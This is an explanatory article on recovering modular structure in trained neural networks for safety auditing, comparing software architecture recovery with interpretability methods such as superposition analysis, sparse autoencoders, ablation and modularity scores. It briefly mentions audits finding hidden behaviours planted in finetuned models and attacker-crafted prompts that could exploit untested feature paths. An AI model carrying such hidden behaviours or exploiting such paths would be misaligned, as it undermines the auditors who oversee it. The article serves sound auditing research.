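# Recovering the modular structure of trained neural networks for safety auditing

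## What modules are and why an auditor wants them

Recovering the modular structure of a trained neural network means dividing its parts into groups, called modules, so that each module does one job and depends little on the others. A module's interface is everything through which it can influence other modules. Software engineers have long done the same with programs whose documentation is missing or out of date, and they call this architecture recovery. With neural networks, much of the interest comes from safety, because an auditor who has to judge whether a network is fit to use would like to check it piece by piece.

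Auditors now mostly check networks from the outside, by running them on test inputs and looking at the outputs. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that such tests cover the possible inputs only sparsely, and that two models with similar test accuracy can behave quite differently on inputs where a small change alters the answer. Running more tests helps less than one might hope, because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The interpretability researcher Olah puts this difficulty at the centre of the whole field in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Tests also miss capabilities. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), developers and users routinely discover new capabilities,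 some of them harmful, in large models years after training.

Dividing a system into modules can greatly reduce the number of checks an auditor needs. A system with forty yes-or-no inputs has 2^40 possible input combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Suppose it consists of four modules, each with its own output and each depending on only ten of the inputs. An auditor can then test all 1,024 combinations for each module in a total of 4,096 checks. The auditor can also spend more time on a module that authorises payments than on one that formats dates. But if a module also depends on an eleventh input that the auditor missed, all 4,096 checks can pass and the system can still fail. Real modules also pass results to each other, so the auditor has to state what can be assumed about each module's input (engineers call such a statement a contract).

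### One small program, divided two ways

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic account of what makes a good module. Its example is a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. The program reads lines of text and produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "cats chase mice" also gives "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase". It then prints the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order.

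Most programmers would divide this program along its flowchart, with one module each for reading, shifting, alphabetising and printing, and another to run them in sequence. The reading module packs the characters into memory, four to a machine word, and the later modules read the text directly from that memory. Parnas prefers a division in which one module stores the lines, and every other module must call its function CHAR(r,w,c) to get character c of word w in line r. He calls the principle information hiding: the designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and confines each to a single module.

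If someone wants to store the characters differently, every module in the flowchart version has to change, but only the storage module in the information-hiding version does, because no other module depends on how it stores anything. The interface is now a few function names and their parameters instead of a set of memory tables. Parnas adds, as a "subjective judgment", that the flowchart version makes sense only as a whole, while a reader can understand the information-hiding version one module at a time, which is the benefit an auditor wants.

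Two years later, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) supplied the vocabulary that engineers still use in *Structured design*. Coupling is how strongly different modules depend on one another. It rises when a connection is complicated or obscure, when it reaches inside a module instead of using the module's interface, and when one module passes another control instructions as well as data. Shared memory, which the flowchart version above uses, is a particularly bad case because it couples every module that uses it to every other, even when their jobs are unrelated. Stevens and colleagues count 150 paths along which an error could spread in a program with only three modules and 25 shared variables.

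Cohesion, which they also call binding, is how strongly the parts inside one module belong together. Their scale runs from coincidental, where the parts have no meaningful relation, to functional, where all the parts serve a single function. They suggest testing a module by describing its purpose in one sentence and looking at the grammar. "Puts the shifts in alphabetical order" passes, but "Reads the lines, packs the characters and builds an index" has three verbs, so it probably describes more than one function. A good division has low coupling and high cohesion, and researchers have since turned both ideas into formulas.

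### Recovering a division that nobody wrote down

Parnas, and Stevens and colleagues, were advising people who had not yet written their programs. Many engineers instead inherit a legacy system, an old program that an organisation still depends on, and nobody can say how it fits together. Link, Behnamghader and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance*, define architecture recovery as working out a system's architecture from what its developers built, such as the source code. The output is usually a set of clusters of source files. The systems can also be newer ones, such as the versions of the Android operating system and two Apache projects, Hadoop and Chukwa, that Link and colleagues worked on.

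A recovered division can differ from the one the designers had in mind. Link and colleagues note that developers may never have implemented some of their decisions, that code can embody decisions nobody consciously made, and that some structure appears only when people use the system in a certain way. A more awkward problem is that the two versions of Parnas's indexing program could turn into identical machine code. Their modules differ in how the designers assigned responsibilities and what each programmer needed to know, and the running program need not preserve any of that. A clean division may also not be available. Stevens and colleagues warn that existing programs are hard to split without making them more complex, because so much of the code overlaps, and they list splitting up an existing program as one cause of coincidental cohesion.

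### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a calculation built from many copies of one simple unit, the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

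Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Layer ℓ computes hℓ(x) = φℓ(hℓ₋₁(x)), where h₀(x) is the input x and φℓ now stands for everything the layer does. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last step produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

Large language models are transformers, which have a slightly different layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Attention layers alternate with layers of ordinary neurons. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Every layer takes its input from the lists, known as the residual stream, and adds its output back to them. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel between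 all the layers.

In Stevens and colleagues' terms, the residual stream is a huge shared memory area. By their way of counting, a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per token has nearly 50 million possible paths, even if influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Many of these paths may carry nothing, because different layers can use different subspaces of the stream. A subspace is a set of directions in the activations, which may combine many individual numbers, and layers that use separate subspaces need not interact. An auditor can't tell from the wiring diagram alone which paths are in use.

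To test what a part of a network does, researchers ablate it, meaning they switch it off or replace its activations with others, and see what changes. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain damage, in which ablating one part harms performance on task A but not on task B, and ablating another part does the reverse.

### How far the comparison with software goes

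With this vocabulary in place, the two recovery problems line up fairly well.

| In a program | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| Source file | Neuron, or a direction across several neurons |
| Function call between files | Weight between neurons, or a measured causal influence |
| Module, as a group of files | Module, as a group of neurons |
| Division that the developers can confirm | No counterpart |

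Olah draws the comparison at a finer grain, with the weights as a compiled program and a neuron as a variable, a single location in memory. Someone has already decided what belongs together in a source file, so a recovery tool for software starts with much of the sorting done. What a neuron represents may not belong together in this way, and Olah notes that many neurons don't make sense individually.

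Programs also carry evidence of their structure that networks lack. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes how people normally write planning documents, then source code, and then compile it. An engineer who recovers an architecture often has the source code, with its names, comments and folders, and can sometimes ask the author. Among the tools that Link and colleagues studied, PKG reports the package structure that the programmers set up, and ARC groups files partly by the words in them. Without the words and folders, the engineer would have only the record of which part depends on which, and that is roughly what someone with a trained network starts with. Networks do come divided into layers and attention heads, which look like modules, but according to Lee and colleagues it is still unclear whether those boundaries correspond to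 meaningful units.

The deeper difference is that people designed the program's modules. When a recovery tool groups the files of a legacy system, researchers can, at least in principle, grade the result against what the designers intended. An ordinary network has no intended division, so a claim about its modules can only be about how its parts depend on each other, and researchers must test it by experiment. Networks have one advantage for such experiments, since anyone who holds the weights can inspect every connection and repeat an ablation as often as they like.

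### Whether training produces modules at all

Modules that nobody designs have to form during training, and there are decent reasons to think that some do. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) recounts that in simulations of evolution, networks became modular when their goals kept changing in a modular way or when connections were penalized. In the paper's own experiments, small networks learn five arithmetic rules at once. With a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, compact sets of weights form that preserve one rule when the researchers silence all other weights, but do worse on the other rules. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) propose that interference could encourage modularity without such a penalty. If the same neurons serve grammar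 and arithmetic, the two kinds of information can collide, and each training step that improves one may damage the other. They tested six language models on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, against 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Ablating one task's neurons cut accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

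Ordinary training may not produce modules. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a small network to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Ordinary training did not find the solution with four separate channels. Early layers can mix the inputs in any number of ways as long as later layers unmix them, so solutions with separate channels are a vanishing fraction of all those that work. Separate channels did appear when the researchers added noise that grew with each neuron's activation, but not when they added noise of constant size. Qian and colleagues show that constant noise amounts to a penalty on squared weights, which is very common in practice, and that this penalty is no higher for mixed channels than for separate ones. Shi and colleagues likewise got larger and less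 selective sets of weights from the squared penalty. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) goes further and hypothesises that conventional training tends to break up what should be one function and entangle the fragments with other functions, so that behaviours that ought to be independent affect each other. Even a visible division in the wiring may not reflect a division of function. In the simple networks of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), the two halves took on different functions only when the wiring between them was extremely sparse.

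These findings conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues' evidence bears most directly on large models, and it is good evidence of specialisation. They also tested GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, and found only a broad split between language and everything else, which suggests that the finer divisions come with the ability to do the tasks. But they looked at the most important neurons for each task, and other domains still lost an average of 2.5 points. An auditor who wants to rule out an influence also needs to know about the weak paths.

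Whether a network looks modular also depends on what counts as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for a double dissociation between two tasks in a small network where most neurons took part in both. Dividing up the neurons gave a score of 0.00, meaning no separation, while dividing the same activations into subspaces gave 0.47. Someone who tried only neurons would have wrongly reported that the network had no modules for those tasks.

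So the auditor has to choose the parts first. Olah would probably consider this step the most important, because in Olah's view reverse engineering is possible only if a network can be broken into understandable features, and modularity may then make it easier. The auditor then records how the parts affect each other in a dependency graph, chooses a score for how good a division is, and searches for a division that scores well. A good score shows only that the graph splits neatly, so the auditor must then test the boundaries by intervening in the running network. Verification has to come after these tests, because a proof about one module is of little use if something outside its stated interface can change what the module does.

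## Choosing the parts and the dependencies to record

An engineer who wants to recover the architecture of a C program has to decide what counts as a dependency between two files. The easiest kind to record is file inclusion. C programmers put working code in source files, such as B.c, and list the functions that other files may use in header files, such as B.h. If A.c needs a function from B.c, the programmer adds a line to A.c that includes B.h, and a standard compiler option lists all the inclusions. Tracing symbol use takes more work, because the engineer has to find which functions and variables each file actually uses and which file defines them.

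Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques*, extracted inclusion and symbol dependencies from five systems. For Bash, a program that runs the commands a user types, the totals are almost equal, at 2,512 inclusions and 2,481 symbol dependencies, but the two graphs connect different files. Non-header files have 1,035 symbol dependencies between them but only 4 inclusions, because a file such as A.c usually includes the header B.h, not B.c. An engineer with only the inclusion graph would therefore miss almost all the direct connections between non-header files.

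Inclusion also creates edges that shouldn't be there. A file can include a header and use nothing in it, and if A.h includes B.h, every file that includes A.h also gets a link to B.h. Largely for these reasons, the Chromium browser has 1,183,799 inclusions but only 297,530 symbol dependencies. Engineers can fix some of inclusion's problems by treating B.c and B.h as a single part, so that including B.h becomes a link to the code in B.c. This works only where the programmers gave the paired files matching names.

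Recording symbol use can also miss dependencies. The tool that Lutellier and colleagues used could not follow function pointers, which are C variables that hold the address of the function to call next. In C++ and Java, one line of code can call any of several versions of a function, depending on what the program is handling, and the engineer has to decide whether to record an edge to every version. Such calls make up more than 75% of the dependencies in ITK, an image-processing toolkit. The engineer must also decide whether to count indirect dependencies, such as A's dependency on C when A uses B and B uses C. Counting them increases the number of edges in ITK from 30,784 to 19,281,510, over a third of all possible edges between its 7,310 files, and none of the recovery tools could process the result.

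Better dependencies generally make the recovered architecture more accurate, though not for every system and every score. A grouping algorithm uses only the graph. If the calls between A.c and B.c are missing from it, the algorithm can't use them to put the two files together. If one file does two unrelated jobs, no grouping of whole files will separate those jobs. Both problems are worse in a neural network, where nobody has sorted the contents into files.

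### Candidate parts and the problem of superposition

The neuron is the obvious part to choose. Neurons already exist in the network, the activation function acts on each one separately, and a researcher can ablate one directly. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

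Attention heads are another ready-made choice. Each head has its own weights and adds its own output to the residual stream, so researchers can ablate heads one at a time. But heads are coarser parts than neurons because a model has far fewer of them, and a head can be polysemantic too.

The usual explanation for polysemantic parts is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as when a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features have to be sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

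A network with two neurons, whose activations can be negative, can store three features this way:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's row, adds the products and turns negative results into zero. A French text with nothing about law or chess gives activations of 1 and 0. The French reading is then 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero, so the feature is recovered perfectly. A French text about law gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both features read 0.5 when they should read 1. If all three features occur together, the activations cancel out and all three readings are zero. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, so storing the third feature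 adds very little error on average.

This is a bigger problem for the auditor, because ablating either neuron affects more than one feature. Ablating neuron 1 removes French completely and lowers the readings for law and chess to 0.75. Ablating neuron 2 leaves French unchanged but makes law and chess indistinguishable, since a text about either now gives a reading of 0.25 for both. Two neurons can't be divided into three modules, one for each feature. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because a two-dimensional space has at most two mutually perpendicular directions.

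A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store only two features, one as (0.71, 0.71) and the other as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three alternatives to superposition. In the other two, the network represents features nonlinearly or doesn't build its representation from features at all, so rotating the axes and listing more directions may both fail. An auditor who finds a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't yet know what kind of part to use instead.

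If superposition is the cause, the auditor needs more parts than there are neurons. Researchers usually get them from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first network's activations. It turns a layer's activations a into a longer list of m features, f = max(0, Wa + b), and then approximates the activations from that list as â = Vf + c. Training minimises |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ). The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero on any given input. The three readings in the example above are features of this kind.

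However, the parts now belong to a second network, which the auditor must also trust. That network's reconstruction is inexact, and the error, a − â, belongs to no feature. The original network may still use this error, so leaving it out of the dependency graph omits a possible path between modules.

An auditor may also find structure where none exists. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found regions of a dead salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. They give the same warning about feature attribution, probing (training a small classifier to read something off the activations) and even some causal analyses. An auditor can guard against this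 by running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network and checking that it finds much less structure.

Researchers can also use components of the weights as the parts, which is called parameter decomposition. An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the activations and look at them along different axes.

### Candidate dependencies

A weight is the closest thing to a function call, because anyone with the network can inspect it without choosing any inputs. In a transformer, neurons in different layers usually have no direct weight between them. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and later neurons read from the stream. Researchers can still calculate a "virtual weight" between two neurons, or between two features, by taking the dot product of the pattern that one writes and the pattern that the other reads.

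Large virtual weights can be meaningless. In the two-neuron example, the virtual weight between a part that writes "French" and a part that reads "law" is −0.5 only because the space has too few dimensions to keep the two features separate. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They expect such weights even between perfectly chosen features, because the features are still connected through a residual stream with too few dimensions. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

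Deleting those edges would be reasonable for understanding ordinary behaviour, but it is risky for a safety claim, since two features that are never active together in ordinary text might be in a prompt that an attacker has written for the purpose. Weight size can also mislead because it is partly arbitrary. If a neuron turns negative values into zero, multiplying its constant and all its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network computing exactly the same function.

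Correlation avoids these problems because it comes from running the network on real inputs and recording which parts are active together. But two neurons that both respond to French will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Correlation can also miss a real dependency. Suppose neurons A and B are each active on half of all inputs, independently, and C is active when exactly one of them is. The correlation between A and C is zero, although switching A on or off always changes C.

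Gradients come closer to measuring influence. The gradient of C with respect to A is the rate at which C would change if A changed by a tiny amount on a particular input. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of C with respect to every earlier part, so the method takes little compute even for a large model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient-based attribution to trace circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a particular task. However, the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of a large one. For example, if C equals A up to a ceiling of 1, and A is currently 3, the gradient is zero, but ablating A would reduce C from 1 to 0.

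The most direct method is to ablate A, run the network again and see what happens to C. This measures causal influence, but only for the inputs tested and the value that replaced A's activation. Ablating each of a million neurons on a thousand inputs also takes a billion runs. And if C takes the larger of two equal activations, ablating either one alone has no effect, so the researcher would have to ablate pairs, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. One compromise is to shortlist edges by gradient and confirm them by ablation, but this misses any edge whose gradient happens to be zero.

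### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla, who found separate subspaces for two tasks in a network where the neurons showed no separation, give the most careful comparison of candidate parts. Saha and colleagues start from a layer's activations h and calculate z = Qh, where Q is a square matrix. They then split z into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and one for everything else. What counts as a part depends on which matrices they allow:

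- At the unit level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each neuron goes into one block whole.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can be any rotation. Each block is then a set of perpendicular directions that may run across many neurons.
- At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. The directions no longer have to be perpendicular.

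The levels are nested, since every reordering is an orthogonal matrix and every orthogonal matrix is invertible. For each level, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a linear readout could do task A from the first block and task B from the second. Then, at every time step, they set one block to zero, converted the result back into ordinary activations and let the network continue running.

The score for a double dissociation is

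DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the researchers meant to damage, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the tasks they meant to spare. The formula takes the weaker of the two intended effects and subtracts the worse of the two side effects.

One set of networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, and got each right about 87% of the time. Ablating the motion block reduced motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Ablating the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is better than it looks because guessing gets half of these questions right, so accuracy can fall by only about 0.37 and the score can hardly go higher than that.

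The main experiment used recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. Each network had 256 neurons and learned eleven tasks. Saha and colleagues compared the Anti task, in which the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with the DM1 task, in which it indicates the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and keeps rising for positive ones. Others used tanh, which maps every input to a value between −1 and 1.

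| Parts | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied mainly during one of the two tasks, so sorting the neurons already worked well. Only 30% did in the tanh networks. The 0.00 comes from ranking neurons by how much they vary in each task, and a learned regrouping of the neurons raised it only to 0.08. Linear maps include all the rotations, so the best linear map must score at least as well as the best rotation. In the softplus column, however, the search found a linear map that scored only 0.70, while the rotation scored 0.73. A low score can therefore mean that the search missed a good division.

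Saha and colleagues tested whether the learned linear maps were so flexible that they would find "modules" in anything. On the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. This is good evidence that the learned maps found something already in the networks.

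The headline results are narrow, though, because they come from Anti and DM1, which have no computation in common. When the researchers paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay, or with one that adds a distracting second input, no linear map scored above 0.052 in either type of network. Such low scores are expected if the tasks share machinery, but they matter for audits. An auditor would very much like to separate finding a security hole in order to fix it from finding one in order to exploit it, and these two tasks probably share most of their computation.

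Ablating the third block in the motion and colour networks cut accuracy on both tasks from 87% to 72%, so neither task's module contains everything the task needs. The remainder is something like the shared memory that Stevens and colleagues warned programmers about.

Saha and colleagues also report that large pretrained models separate content from style in images, and grammar from meaning in text. They used ablation only on the recurrent networks, although the paper's abstract describes the pretrained-model results as coming from ablation too. For the pretrained models, they found each item's nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared the relevant property. After a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace of the image model Swin-Base were 16.1 times as likely to share an image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 after a rotation and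 only 1.1 with the layer's original coordinates. Language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

So the information is separable, but retrieval can't show that the rest of the model uses it separately. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicts the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77), and another predicts the strength of the colour signal about as well (R² = 0.76), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the next step for the pretrained models. Until someone does those tests, an auditor should not count content and style, or grammar and meaning, as modules.

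### The renewed case for neurons

All this suggests that neurons are poor parts, which had been the common view for several years. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

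According to the essay, neurons grow by extending what they already do. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the end result might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata also withdraws a well-known example of superposition that he and Olah found in 2019, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. Re-examination showed that no later neuron reads that combination. When Cammarata retrained the image model InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

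The measurements behind the argument are more useful to an auditor than the 90% figure. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model distinguished passages where that neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic.

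Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research done at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, while much earlier work studied what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts, so a single neuron can be a good part without being a module. Arora and colleagues had already found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which removes one of the main reasons for training a second network.

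Most replies so far concern how far these results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Individual neurons may be easy to read, but a graph with 286,000 active nodes for a single token is not. This is a strong reason to want modules even if Cammarata is right. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) presents no new data but calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and other malicious prompts, which are exactly the inputs an auditor cares about.

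The disagreement with Saha and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because the two sides partly measured different things. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap studied neurons inside a transformer's neuron layers, where an activation function acts on each one. For language models, Saha and colleagues used the representation near the end of the model, averaged over tokens, which is presumably the residual stream. No activation function acts on the stream's numbers one by one, so there is little reason to expect any single number to be meaningful. The tanh result is harder to explain this way, since tanh does act on each neuron. But it comes from networks of 256 neurons, and the softplus networks, trained on the same tasks, gave results much closer to Cammarata's.

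If neurons are good parts, an auditor can skip the second network and has no leftover to account for. The 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would still matter, since a model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 40,000 to 80,000 of them would be unexplained. An average rise in loss of 2.9% could also hide a large change in some rare and dangerous behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For now, neurons are a good place to look for problems, but finding none there is only weak evidence that a model has none.

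If subspaces are the right parts, the auditor has to name the two functions in advance and have examples of each, because the method learns Q from those examples. The method can check whether a model keeps two known abilities separate, but it can't find a module that nobody thought to look for. It is probably sensible to try neurons first, then rotations, then linear maps, and to use sparse autoencoder features where there are signs of real superposition, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct as a part.

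Even if every neuron were easy to understand, an auditor would still have to decide which connections to record as edges, since interference weights can connect parts that are easy to understand. In a safety audit, a false edge leads to an unnecessary check, but a missing edge, like the thousand or so that inclusion misses in Bash, can hide the path by which a failure spreads. An auditor should therefore err towards recording too many edges, but only up to a point, because a graph like ITK's, with over a third of all possible edges, may have no useful modules left to find.

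## Scoring a division by coupling and cohesion

Stevens and colleagues expected a person to judge coupling and cohesion by reading the program, but a computer comparing thousands of divisions needs a formula. The formulas in use all take a dependency graph and a partition, which assigns every part to exactly one module, and return a single number.

A network of six neurons is enough to show how they differ. Signals run from A1 through A2 and A3 to B1, B2 and B3, with two shortcuts:

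| Connection | Weight |
|---|---|
| A1→A2 and A2→A3 | 4 each |
| A1→A3 | 2 |
| A3→B1 | 2 |
| B1→B2 and B2→B3 | 4 each |
| B1→B3 | 2 |

The obvious partition puts the A neurons in one module and the B neurons in another. Each module then has an internal weight of 10, and the weight between them is 2.

### Four formulas

Software engineers often use TurboMQ, which starts by giving each module a cluster factor:

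CF = μ / (μ + ½ε)

Here μ is the total weight inside the module and ε is the total weight crossing its boundary in either direction. A module scores higher when a larger share of its link weight is internal. Both modules in the example score 10/(10 + 1) = 10/11, or 0.91. A module with no internal links scores 0, a rule that *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) states explicitly. TurboMQ is the sum of the cluster factors, which is 1.82 in this example.

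The recovery tool Bunch starts from random partitions and searches for one with the highest score. *E-SC4R* (2021) explains that this approach assumes good software consists of cohesive subsystems with loose coupling between them. A legacy system may not be structured this way, in which case the best-scoring partition may not be the one its developers intended.

Researchers who study neural networks often use the normalized cut, or n-cut. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, define it as

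n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

where the sum runs over the modules X. W(X, rest) is the weight crossing the boundary of X, using absolute values so that negative weights count too. The volume, vol(X), adds up the weights of all the connections of every neuron in X, so it counts each internal link twice. Each module in the example has a volume of 2 × 10 + 2 = 22, and the n-cut is 2/22 + 2/22 = 0.18. Lower is better.

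Filan and colleagues also give a more intuitive interpretation of the n-cut. Suppose someone picks one of the k modules at random, then picks one end of a link in that module, with heavier links more likely. The chance that the link leads out of the module is the n-cut divided by k, or 9% in the example.

TurboMQ and the n-cut are equivalent for a fixed number of modules. A module's term in the n-cut is ε/(2μ + ε) and its cluster factor in TurboMQ is 2μ/(2μ + ε), so the two add up to 1. TurboMQ is therefore k minus the n-cut, where k is the number of modules. If two partitions have the same k, the one with the higher TurboMQ has the lower n-cut.

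Newman's modularity, Q, compares the weight inside each module with what chance would put there. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where l is the number of links inside a module, L is the number in the whole graph, and d is the module's volume. The second term is the share of links that would fall inside the module if someone reconnected all the links at random but left each node with as many as before. In *Analysis of weighted networks*, Newman extends such measures to weighted graphs by treating a link of weight 4 as four parallel links. In the example, each module contributes 10/22 − (22/44)² = 0.205, so Q is 0.41.

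Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler measure, C, the share of squared weight that lies inside modules:

C = (sum of w² inside modules) / (sum of all w²)

Golechha and colleagues apply C to one layer's weights at a time, but it also works for a whole graph. The squared weights inside the two modules add up to 72 and the crossing link adds 4, so C is 72/76, or about 0.95. Golechha and colleagues reject Q partly because they think it assumes that every link is either present or absent. Newman's extension removes that objection, but they also want a score that penalizes large crossing weights more than small ones, which Q doesn't do.

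Squaring has a drawback for an auditor. If four links of weight 0.5 replaced the single crossing link, the total crossing weight would still be 2 and the other scores would not change. C would rise to 0.99, even though the auditor would have four paths to check instead of one.

All four scores get worse if A3 moves into the B module:

| Partition | TurboMQ | TurboMQ per module | n-cut | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
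| A1 A2 A3 / B1 B2 B3 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| A1 A2 / A3 B1 B2 B3 | 1.37 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| A1 A2 / A3 B1 / B2 B3 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| All six together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

*A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) criticises TurboMQ for collapsing cohesion and coupling into one score, and the other measures do this too. A module with an internal weight of 1,000 and a crossing weight of 200 has a cluster factor of 10/11, the same as the modules in the example. High cohesion can therefore hide a lot of coupling, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to check modules separately.

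### How many modules each score favours

The third row of the table splits the network into three pairs. More than half the total weight crosses a boundary, yet TurboMQ is slightly higher than in the second row, where only A3 is out of place. This happens because TurboMQ adds up the cluster factors, so a partition with many mediocre modules can score well. Two thousand modules with a cluster factor of 0.2 score 400, while ten with a factor of 0.9 score 9.

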